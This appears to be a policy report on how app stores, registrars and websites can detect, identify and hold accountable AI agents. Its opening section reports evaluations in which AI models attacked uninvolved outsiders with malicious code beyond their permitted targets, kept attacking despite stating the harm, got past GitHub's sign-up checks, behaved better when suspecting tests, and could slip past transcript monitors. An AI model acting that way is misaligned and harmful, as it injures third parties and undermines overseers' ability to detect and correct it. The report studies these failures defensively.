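AISI next tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model made up the responses from websites and other systems, so nothing reached a real person. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and read the models' written reasoning to find out why the others stopped.

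| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
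| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

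Some of the practical barriers were gates that companies control. In one run, Mythos 5 dropped its plan after it failed to get an email account and a CAPTCHA blocked it from opening a GitHub account. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary sign-up checks can stop an agent that has not stopped on its own.

But an AI model simulating the internet determined whether the CAPTCHA stopped the agent, and in the real incident Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks. The simulation therefore shows that a refusal can make an agent give up, but not how often a real gatekeeper would refuse it.

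Telling the agent it was about to harm somebody worked much less well. The researchers replayed the original incident, again without a real internet connection, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every replay. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

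Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This is a problem for any gate that relies on an agent's declarations. A store could ask an agent whether its app might harm anyone and get a sensible reply that might have little to do with what the agent did next.

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated challenges, but they were more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility without prompting in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from models behaving well because they think they are being tested.

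GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, is hard to assess for a different reason. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that before its release the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. But in 89% of runs in the later study, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might be more careful on the real internet.

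### Counting what nobody noticed

Researchers running an experiment know how many attempts were made and which ones failed. But they can't responsibly release real malware into an app store, so they either test something harmless, as in CRUX, or simulate the gatekeeper, as AISI did. In a real incident, an agent attempts something harmful and a real gatekeeper responds, but the public hears about it only if somebody notices. Known incidents therefore probably make gates look better than they are, as do Apple's published totals.

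Searching the agents' own records can uncover incidents that the gatekeepers missed. Anthropic did this after discovering four other cases in which its models had acted on real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

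That suggests such incidents are rare, at least in the records Anthropic searched. But an AI reviewer can miss bad conduct that another model has justified in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident for this reason. A developer also can't search transcripts it doesn't keep, such as those of an agent that a criminal runs on their own computer.

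AISI and Anthropic had also switched off safeguards that ordinary customers can't remove. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. The incidents show what these models can do without those safeguards, but they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is also the main argument for gates outside the laboratory.

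Neither the CRUX run nor the AISI incident measures a miss rate. To measure one, researchers would have to submit a large number of apps with known violations and count how many the store approved, with the store's agreement and a guarantee that none would reach the public. The 2013 study of fake Twitter accounts is a precedent, since it had the company's permission. If Apple's reviewers approved five out of 100 planted apps, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. At the $25 that CRUX paid to build and submit an app, 100 apps would cost about $2,500.

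## Identifying agents and tying them to a responsible person

The GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted in July 2026 couldn't know that one agent was running several of the accounts, or that a government institute was responsible for it. A website can get this kind of information in two ways. It can infer from a visitor's behavior that the visitor is software, or the agent can identify itself in a way the site can verify. Inference can expose agents whose operators would rather hide them, but it doesn't give the site anyone to contact. Identification can provide a contact, but only if the operator chooses to take part.

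### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Many agents now work inside an ordinary browser on their user's computer. Their requests come from a home internet connection and carry the same browser description as the user's requests, so a site can't rely on either to tell the agent from the user.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested what still distinguishes agents from people. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify whether a person or an agent made each visit, and which agent it was.

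The classifier's score is its F1 averaged over all eight kinds of visitor. For Comet, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of visits labelled "Comet" that came from Comet, and recall (R) is the share of Comet's visits that were labelled "Comet". A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Information the classifier used | F1 on familiar tasks | Lowest F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---:|---:|
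| Technical details of the browser | 0.82 | not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movements | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Technical details such as screen size and fonts were poor identifiers, mainly because three of the agents looked alike. Behaviour was much more revealing, because the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked and their text appeared all at once or faster than anyone can type.

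The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. They fell when the classifier was tested on a new task, and a real website has many more than three tasks. The test also included only about 109 human visits. A classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in a sample that small. Students also aren't typical of everyone online. A blind person may navigate by keyboard without moving a mouse, and someone with a password manager may fill in a form instantly, so a site could mistake either of them for an agent.

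As with app review, even a small error rate produces many false positives if most visitors are people. A classifier like this may be accurate enough to decide which visitors must pass another check, but not which to turn away.

The classifier can also be too slow. It needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of information, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most of the agents had finished the task by then. A shop could still hold an order it had just received, but a forum might already have published the post.

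*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) suggests that detection may also be fragile. Only one classifier in the study caught every agent, and it relied on incidental signs, such as missing scroll events, rather than anything specific to agents. A routine update that changed how an agent scrolls could defeat that classifier, even if nobody meant to evade it.

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Meta's Manus. The other six completed their tasks. The study didn't test Cloudflare's stronger, paid detection. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, which is probably why the controls recognised it. An operator who saw that result would have a good reason not to identify its agent.

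### What a signed request proves

Any program can identify itself as a well-known agent, because the description it sends to a website is only text. Websites can check an agent's identity with a digital signature. The agent's operator creates two linked large numbers, called keys, and publishes one while keeping the other private. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

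Web Bot Auth applies this idea to web requests. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The document was still a draft in September 2026, but several companies that sell bot detection had already adopted the method.

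Suppose Sam uses a shopping agent that a company runs for its customers. A signed request would work like this:

1. The company publishes its public key in a file at a standard address on its own website. If it wants Cloudflare to recognise the agent, it also registers the agent and that address with Cloudflare.
2. When the agent asks a shop for a page, it adds three lines to the request. One gives the address of the key file. Another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, when the signature was created, when it expires and which key to use, along with a random value meant for a single use. The last line is the signature itself.
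3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the signature was made for this shop and hasn't expired. If the shop keeps a record of the random values, it can reject a copy of an earlier request.

The example signature in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* expires after an hour and covers the name of the site and the address of the key file. Including the site's name prevents a dishonest shop from reusing the signature at another shop. The expiry time limits how long somebody who copies the request can use it, and Cloudflare recommends keeping that time short. But this signature doesn't cover the particular page or anything the agent types into a form, so by itself it can't prove what the agent asked for.

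If every check succeeds, the shop knows that the request came from someone with the company's private key. It doesn't know which customer the agent is working for, whether that customer approved the purchase, or whether the agent is following an instruction that an attacker planted. The company itself may also be dishonest, since a fraudster can buy a domain for $2 and publish a key on it.

The signature is still useful because a key can acquire a reputation. If an agent causes trouble, the shop can complain to the company, which can look up the customer. The shop can also block the key, but if thousands of people use the same service, that would block all of them for one customer's behaviour. Somebody who runs an open-source agent at home would have a key with no reputation, because no shop would have seen it before.

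### Signing up through Stripe

A signed request identifies the company that runs an agent, but the agent still needs an account in its principal's name. Stripe and Cloudflare's April 2026 arrangement addresses this by starting from the customer.

Sam logs in to Stripe and asks his agent to put the dashboard online. The agent retrieves a machine-readable catalogue of available services and chooses a domain and hosting from Cloudflare. Stripe then attests to Sam's identity. Cloudflare automatically creates an account if none exists under his email address; otherwise, Sam must grant access to his existing account himself. Cloudflare then returns a credential that lets the agent register the domain and deploy the code.

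The agent never sees Sam's card number. Stripe instead gives Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can use to bill him up to the default limit of $100 a month per provider.

| Task | Ordinary sign-up | Sign-up through Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who the customer is | Cloudflare | Stripe |
| Collect the card details | Cloudflare | Stripe |
| Accept the terms of service | Sam | Sam |
| Deal with harmful sites and domains | Cloudflare | Cloudflare |

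Stripe therefore now checks the customer's identity at sign-up, but Cloudflare is still responsible for dealing with abuse discovered later.

The spending limit mainly protects Sam from his own agent. In its announcement, Cloudflare raises the worry that an agent might start buying dozens of domains. If domains cost $10 each, the limit would stop Sam's agent at ten, but at $2 each the agent could buy fifty. Because a phishing site costs so little to set up, a spending limit does little to limit harm.

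The arrangement protects against fraudsters only as well as Stripe's checks do. It has one advantage over separate sign-ups, because Stripe handles a customer's payments to every provider in the scheme, while each provider sees only the payments made to it. If one customer opened accounts at ten hosting companies in a day, Stripe could notice and cut off payment to all of them.

The bigger risk comes from other companies taking Stripe's place, because Cloudflare offers the same role to any platform with signed-in users, such as a company that makes a coding agent. Some of these platforms may know nothing about a user except an email address. Fraudsters would choose the platform with the weakest check, and Cloudflare's sign-up would be no stronger than that check. To prevent this, Cloudflare could require a minimum standard of identity check, or limit what accounts from platforms with weaker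 checks can do.

### Agents that pay by card

Online shops have tried for years to block bots, but some bots now bring paying customers. Visa and Mastercard have each designed a way for shops to recognise these bots.

In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare and built on Web Bot Auth. Visa vets an agent's operator and makes the agent's public key available to shops. The agent signs its requests, and the signature indicates whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

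Under Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers the agent and issues a token that replaces the customer's card number. The token is tied to that agent and to what the customer has allowed it to do. Mastercard also uses signed requests so that shops can recognise registered agents.

The two schemes differ in who does the main check. Under Visa's protocol, the shop or a company such as Cloudflare has to verify the signature, and can turn away an unknown agent before it reaches the checkout. With Mastercard's token, the card network can refuse a payment that breaks the customer's limits, even if the shop checked nothing. Visa also offers payment tokens for agents, so in practice the two companies differ less than these two schemes do.

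Both schemes are aimed at criminals who pose as somebody's shopping agent or steal card details from one. They can also provide evidence in a dispute by showing which agent made the purchase. But if Sam lets his agent spend $200 on office supplies and it spends the money on the wrong ones, the payment will look valid. Neither scheme covers agents that sell, which still need a merchant account.

### Proving who gave the order

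Researchers have proposed more general systems, which differ mainly in the kind of abuse they are meant to prevent.

In their work on infrastructure for agents, Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent an identifier and tying it to the legal identity of a person or company, so that an agent that causes harm can be traced. The identifier could also link to other information, such as who has certified the agent. It could work like a car's number plate, which doesn't show the owner's name but lets the police look it up. An identifier would have given the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted a way to reach AISI. However, somebody would have to maintain the register of identifiers and names, and decide who may look up a name.

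*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses a different threat, in which an agent exceeds its authority or falsely claims to act for someone. It extends the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. A site would receive three linked digital documents: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one recording what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long.

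This would largely solve the registrar's problem when one customer buys forty domains in an hour. The registrar can go ahead if Sam's delegation allows forty names at a total cost of up to $500, or refuse the other 39 if it allows only one. The delegation would also stop an attacker who had taken control of the agent from exceeding those limits. A fraudster would authorise everything, but would at least have to attach some identity to the authorisation.

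The hard part is writing the delegation, because a user is more likely to tell an agent to "get the business online" than to say how many domains it may buy. South and colleagues suggest translating ordinary instructions into precise rules that a person can inspect. If the rules are too narrow, the agent will keep asking for permission, and if they are too broad, they won't prevent much.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way to stop one person from posing as thousands. A trusted issuer, perhaps a government, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

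Roughly, the holder's software combines a secret s with the name of a website to compute a pseudonym, P = f(s, site), where f is infeasible to reverse. The holder always has the same pseudonym at GitHub, so they can't use one credential to open two accounts there, and a GitHub ban lasts. At a registrar, the holder would have a different pseudonym. Even if GitHub, the registrar and the issuer compared records, they couldn't tell that both pseudonyms belonged to one person.

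The credential relies on AI not yet being able to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. It limits how many accounts an agent can open, because a fraudster who wants 1,000 accounts at one site needs credentials from 1,000 people. If people lent theirs for $20 each, that would cost $20,000, compared with about $100 for British phone verifications. If they lent them for $1, the protection would be much weaker. The credential doesn't prove that a person is at the keyboard, because people can let their agents use it.

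The privacy that makes the credential attractive also makes it harder for gatekeepers to catch repeat offenders. A phisher banned by one registrar could go to another with a clean record, because the credential is designed to prevent the two companies from matching their customer records. Governments at ICANN are encouraging registrars to share information so that they can catch such people. Registrars could still compare payment details, but their customers would then lose much of the anonymity that the credential gave them.

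### When agents don't identify themselves

All these systems cover only agents whose operators choose to use them. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern, four of the seven agents they tested, as examples of agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth. These are ordinary commercial or open-source products, and a fraudster has much more reason than their developers to make an agent look like a person.

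The usual reply is that a gatekeeper doesn't need to detect every hidden agent if it limits what unidentified visitors can do. GitHub's restrictions on newcomers' code already work this way. A registrar could let anyone buy three domain names a day but require proof of identity and delegation to buy forty. A fraudster who didn't provide that proof could buy only three a day with each account.

This reply works well for actions that few ordinary people need, but less well for common ones, such as buying a book or opening an email account. A hidden agent looks like a person, so a limit on unidentified visitors also applies to every person who hasn't proved who they are. A limit loose enough not to hinder those people won't hinder an agent either. A fraudster can also spread the work over many accounts, and then the cost of each account matters more than the limit.

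Operators also need to gain something by identifying their agents. Honest operators will probably sign their agents if a site gives signed agents higher limits or fewer puzzles, but they won't if the site uses the signature mainly to block those agents.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A website can also make identification a condition of use and sue anyone who ignores it. Amazon's case against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, is the main test of this in the United States.

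According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves in the description that a browser sends with each request. Agents must not imitate human behaviour, and they must answer truthfully when asked on the site whether they are human. In a notice to sellers on its store, Amazon set similar rules for the agents they use.

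Perplexity's Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get round it within 24 hours. In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued in November.

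Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon would probably win, because it hadn't authorised the access even if its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later.

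On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, and *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes this in detail. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

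They were also unconvinced that Amazon would suffer serious harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that they found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unpersuasive and thought it had weak evidence that the assistant might choose a worse price or product. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically right.

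The court ruled only on what counts as access under the two hacking laws, not on whether agents have to identify themselves. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) quotes the court's statement that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke a contract or committed some other civil wrong. The result might also differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact the website directly. Two of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, run in the cloud rather than on the user's computer.

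Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case was then back before the district court, and the question of identification was still open.

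Contract law may be poorly suited to this. The people who accepted Amazon's conditions are its customers, and Amazon has little to gain from suing them or closing their accounts. It would much rather act against the agent's developer, which may never have accepted those conditions.

Amazon has acted against other agents without waiting for a ruling. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. The block shows that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's traffic without a signature, but its earlier barrier against Comet lasted less than a day.

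## What gatekeepers would have to change, and what it would cost

When Amazon blocked Muse, it also turned away honest customers who wanted to shop through it. Gatekeepers that want to keep such customers have other options, most of which work without telling agents from people because they make abuse more expensive for both.

### Slow starts and deposits

A gatekeeper can tightly limit what a new account does at first and relax the limit as the account behaves well. GitHub does roughly this when it holds newcomers' code, and ICANN's policymakers are considering a similar limit on bulk domain purchases.

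The main drawback is delay. Suppose a registrar lets a new customer buy three names in the first month and doubles the monthly allowance after each month without a complaint. Sam, whose agent needs forty names, would get 21 in the first three months and the rest in the fourth. A fraudster who opened a hundred accounts at once could get 4,500 names over the same four months. Unless accounts are expensive to replace, the limit may hinder Sam more than the fraudster.

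A refundable deposit could give Sam a faster route. The registrar would return it if nobody found abuse within a set time. On average, it would cost an honest customer about D(rt + f), where D is the deposit, r is the annual interest rate, t is the holding time in years, and f is the chance of wrongly losing the deposit. With 10% interest and a 2% risk of a mistake, a $100 deposit held for three months would cost Sam about $4.50 on average. An abuser with an 80% chance of getting caught would lose about $82.50. A flat fee couldn't penalize abuse specifically, because Sam and the abuser would pay the same amount.

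Merchants' banks already do something similar when they hold back part of a risky seller's revenue, but most drug sellers still kept selling through another bank.

Deposits also tie up a lot of honest people's money. If Apple held $100 for three months on each of its 9.1 million yearly submissions, developers would have about $230 million locked up at any time. A company would hardly notice $100, but a student in a poor country might give up. A gatekeeper that kept forfeited deposits would profit from finding abuse, so the money should probably go to somebody else.

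### Checking again after approval

Only a later check can catch an app that turns fraudulent after approval. Rechecking all 2.2 million of Apple's apps at ten minutes each would take about 370,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 200 people. If Apple rechecked a random 10% each month, an altered app would go unchecked for about ten months on average.

It would therefore make sense to start with popular apps and those from new accounts. Automatic scans, like ClawHub's daily ones, are much cheaper. But neither method is likely to catch an app that shows its harmful content only to selected users.

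Repeated checks also make it more likely that an honest app will wrongly fail one. If each check wrongly fails 0.5% of honest apps, and the mistakes are independent, monthly checks would fail almost 6% of them at least once a year. A small business could lose an app it depends on even though nobody had changed the app.

### Linked accounts and shared warnings

Investigating connected accounts works better against a persistent abuser than removing one account at a time. Twitter seems to have made very few mistakes in its 2013 purge, but it could rely on accounts that researchers had bought directly from the sellers. A shared payment card or server is much weaker evidence.

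Gatekeepers could also warn each other. FUNNULL, which supplied websites to scammers, spread its purchases over several registrars, and none of the registrars had to share what they knew with the others.

Shared warnings would spread mistakes too. If ten companies each wrongly flag 2% of honest customers, and their mistakes are independent, someone who deals with all ten has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag. That person would usually lose one account without sharing, but all ten if every company acted automatically on the others' warnings. It would be safer to share the evidence, let it expire and leave each company to decide for itself. Even then, rivals that agree on whom to refuse may get into trouble under competition law.

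### Audits with planted tests

Nobody can tell whether any of these changes works without knowing the miss rate, which is the share of rule-breaking apps that reviewers approve. An independent auditor could measure it by submitting test apps that break the rules. A thousand of them would hardly add to a store's workload, and if reviewers approved 50, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points.

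The auditor should also submit 1,000 harmless apps, since a store could otherwise lower its miss rate by rejecting more apps of every kind. At $25 apiece, as in the CRUX test, all 2,000 would cost $50,000, plus the auditor's time.

Apple could easily afford an audit that submits planted apps and publishes the share its reviewers miss. Publishing that miss rate is a more likely obstacle, because it would embarrass the company, give victims of missed apps evidence for a lawsuit and show abusers which store to try first. A regulator might therefore have to insist, as the UK's did over Apple's review times. The audit would also become less useful if the planted apps stopped resembling the ones abusers submit.

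| Change | What it makes harder | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new accounts | Bulk abuse from fresh accounts | GitHub's hold on newcomers' code | Honest newcomers wait |
| Refundable deposits | Using accounts up quickly | Revenue held back by merchants' banks | People with little money stay out |
| Repeated checks | Altering an approved product | Apple's removals of altered apps | Staff time and surprise removals |
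| Linked-account investigations | Returning after a ban | Twitter's 2013 purge | Innocent people with something in common |
| Shared warnings | Moving to another company | FUNNULL's use of several registrars | One mistake follows a customer everywhere |
| Named responsible person | Hiding behind an agent | AISI's July 2026 incident | Privacy, and people without the right documents |
| Published miss rates | Nothing directly | Meta's samples of fake accounts | Embarrassment and lawsuits |

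The Twitter purge had a measurable effect, but it didn't last. FUNNULL and the AISI incident show that a problem exists, but not that the proposed change would solve it.

### Android's identity check

Google is now trying out one of these changes, the named responsible person, on a large scale. On 30 September 2026 it began to block normal installation of some Android apps in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Apps from participating stores must now come from developers whose identity Google has verified (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rule will start to apply in every other country in January 2027, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). It will first cover seven app distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's store, and then, over several months, every other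 source, including direct downloads from websites.

The rule applies to certified devices, which come with Google's services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

Developers have to supply a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. A full account costs $25. An organisation also needs a D-U-N-S number, which is free but can take up to 28 days. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the process to an "ID check at the airport", which is separate from bag screening, because Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't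 review the app.

Google's new identity check for Android developers is meant to stop repeat offenders, who can currently return under a new name after Google takes an app down. daily.dev's *Android developer verification* summarises Google's main evidence, that malware is 90 times as prevalent in sources outside Google Play as on it. This suggests where the malware is, but not how much an identity check would reduce it. Google also reviews the apps on Google Play, and the new rule doesn't extend that review to apps distributed elsewhere.

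The UltraMob spyware would have been a good test of the rule. Its Android version spread through fake support pages, which the first phase doesn't cover. Once the rule covers every source, the operators would have to register their app or persuade each victim to go through a slow bypass. But they apparently used a small company to pass Apple's identity check, and they could presumably do that again.

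An ordinary fraudster might pay $25 for the account and about $40 for a stolen identity, if Google accepts a scan of a document. Replacing both every day would cost almost $2,000 a month, but someone who kept an account for six months would hardly notice the cost. How well the rule works therefore depends heavily on how quickly Google finds bad apps.

AI agents don't change developer verification much. Google has launched APIs that let software register apps in bulk, so a developer could verify his identity once and have an agent register his apps. A fraudster who passed the identity check could do the same until Google closed the account.

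Google has made two exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying or showing ID. The cap, which Google raised from 20, prevents mass distribution but not spyware aimed at a handful of people. Experienced users can also install unregistered apps through Google's "advanced flow". The campaign Keep Android Open lists its steps, which include changing a hidden setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) describes the flow's checkpoints as protection against coercion. The wait should help, because phone scammers rely on victims not having time to think.

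### What independent developers object to

More than 40 organisations have signed an open letter asking Google to drop mandatory developer registration for Android apps distributed outside its own store. Nextcloud (2026), a software company that signed the letter, has published the text. The other signatories include F-Droid, Proton and the Tor Project, according to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* (2026) quotes their complaint that Google is extending its authority into channels "where it has no legitimate operational role".

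The campaigners also worry about what Google might do under government pressure. Keep Android Open accuses it of removing legal apps to satisfy authoritarian governments. A developer who writes an app for protesters under such a government may have good reason not to give Google a name and address. Google says it will handle government requests for developers' information through the same legal process as before, but that may not reassure such a developer.

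The campaigners don't trust the bypass either. Google delivers it through Google Play Services, an add-on that the company can update without changing the operating system, so Google could make the bypass harder to use or remove it at any time.

By Google's figures, registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations, so few people will notice the rule. In June Google said that registration covered nearly all installations from Google Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. These figures count installations, so they mostly reflect popular apps. An open-source app with 500 users barely affects them, and its author may be an unpaid volunteer who would rather abandon the app than register.

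### When a gatekeeper refuses the wrong person

Android's new rule also makes a wrongful ban more serious. A developer whom Google bans from its store can currently offer the same app elsewhere. If the developer lost verified status under the new rule, users could no longer install the app normally from any source.

A 2016 dispute shows how an innocent link between accounts can count against a developer. Apple removed Dash, a reference app for programmers, and closed the account of its developer, Bogdan Popescu, over fake reviews. Popescu said the reviews came from a relative's account, which he had paid for with his own card years earlier. Apple said it had found almost 1,000 fraudulent reviews across the two accounts and had given a warning, which Popescu said he never received. Apple first told him the decision was final, and phoned him to discuss restoring the account only after press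 coverage that most developers couldn't count on getting.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. The OECD summary *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud* states that Apple's system wrongly flagged legitimate developers in 2025 and caused them economic harm. This is weak evidence, because the summary was written by an AI system, names no developer, and wrongly describes all of Apple's two million rejected submissions as malicious.

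Even a low error rate would affect many people. Apple removed 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, so if 1% of those removals were mistakes, nearly 2,000 developers lost their accounts unfairly. A proper appeals process would not cost much. If one in ten of all removed developers appealed and each case took an hour, about 11 full-time employees could handle them.

Small gatekeepers have less money to handle appeals, and ICANN's contracts don't require registrars to hear them. They could start by telling customers which account or website caused the problem and having a different employee review the customer's reply. Honest customers need that information to answer an accusation, although it would also help some dishonest ones.

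Whether a gatekeeper suspends a service before or after hearing from the customer should depend on the harm. A registrar can reasonably suspend a fake bank page first. If the customer has had a clean record for five years and the evidence is a shared payment card, it should ask the customer first.

### When safety suits the gatekeeper

The mistakes so far have been honest, but Google, Amazon and Apple also compete with some of the software they screen. Every agent poses some risk, so a company in that position can always find a true reason to refuse a rival's agent while accepting a similar risk from its own. Outsiders can't easily challenge the decision, because the evidence is in the company's records. Better screening doesn't solve this, and most of the changes above would give the gatekeeper more information and more discretion.

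Google shows how mixed a company's motives can be. In a case brought by the video game company Epic Games, a court ordered Google to stop punishing developers who use competing app stores. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, October 2026) reported that Google had begun to let rival stores distribute themselves through Google Play. But Google is also making the developers who supply those stores register with it, and EFF warned that compulsory registration could give Google a new way to protect its monopoly.

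In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues more broadly against leaving such decisions to platforms. He says companies already use AI against their customers, for example when an airline's pricing software raises fares to the most each traveller will pay. An agent that searched every airline for the customer would counter this, but only if the airlines gave it access. His examples of platforms that keep such tools out are Amazon, which blocks ChatGPT, and Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop an AI search company from using data from its messaging service Slack.

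Boulos doubts that existing law can fix this. Competition law deals with the abuse of monopoly power, but companies without a monopoly also refuse agents. Anti-discrimination law doesn't help because the platforms impose the same restrictions on everyone. He therefore wants a right of access that would bar platforms from refusing people because of the software they use to reach them. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right, but his point about the gap in the law doesn't depend on that.

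The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on the largest digital platforms without requiring proof that they harmed competition. *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU ordered Google in July 2026 to open Android to rival AI assistants. *La Comisión Europea exige a Google que abra Android a IA* (Público, 2026) gives the deadline as July 2027.

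The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to types of service on a fixed list. It covers an assistant built into a listed service, such as a social network, but Göhsl (2025) argues in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* that an independent shopping agent fits none of the listed types. On that reading, the DMA would not cover such an agent even if millions of people used it to choose what to buy and shops depended on it as much as they now depend on Amazon. Göhsl suggests either defining the covered services more generally or letting the European Commission add new ones.

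ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from a law and economics research centre, agrees that the Digital Markets Act may not cover independent agents but warns against regulating them too early. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly despite the established companies' advantages. That is a fair argument against treating every new agent company as a future monopoly, but it is less relevant to whether an existing platform should be free to block those companies' agents.

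### What the gatekeepers can answer

Gatekeepers can reply that they often pay when an agent goes wrong. A merchant's bank covers disputed payments if the merchant disappears, and a shop may have to refund a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing. If the law forces a company to admit an agent, it seems unfair to leave that company with all the losses.

Security, which Amazon raised in its complaint about Muse, is also a real concern. If an agent company stored the login details of a million people, a single break-in could expose them all. A right of access that ignored security would also help fraudsters, because they can be customers who use software to act for them.

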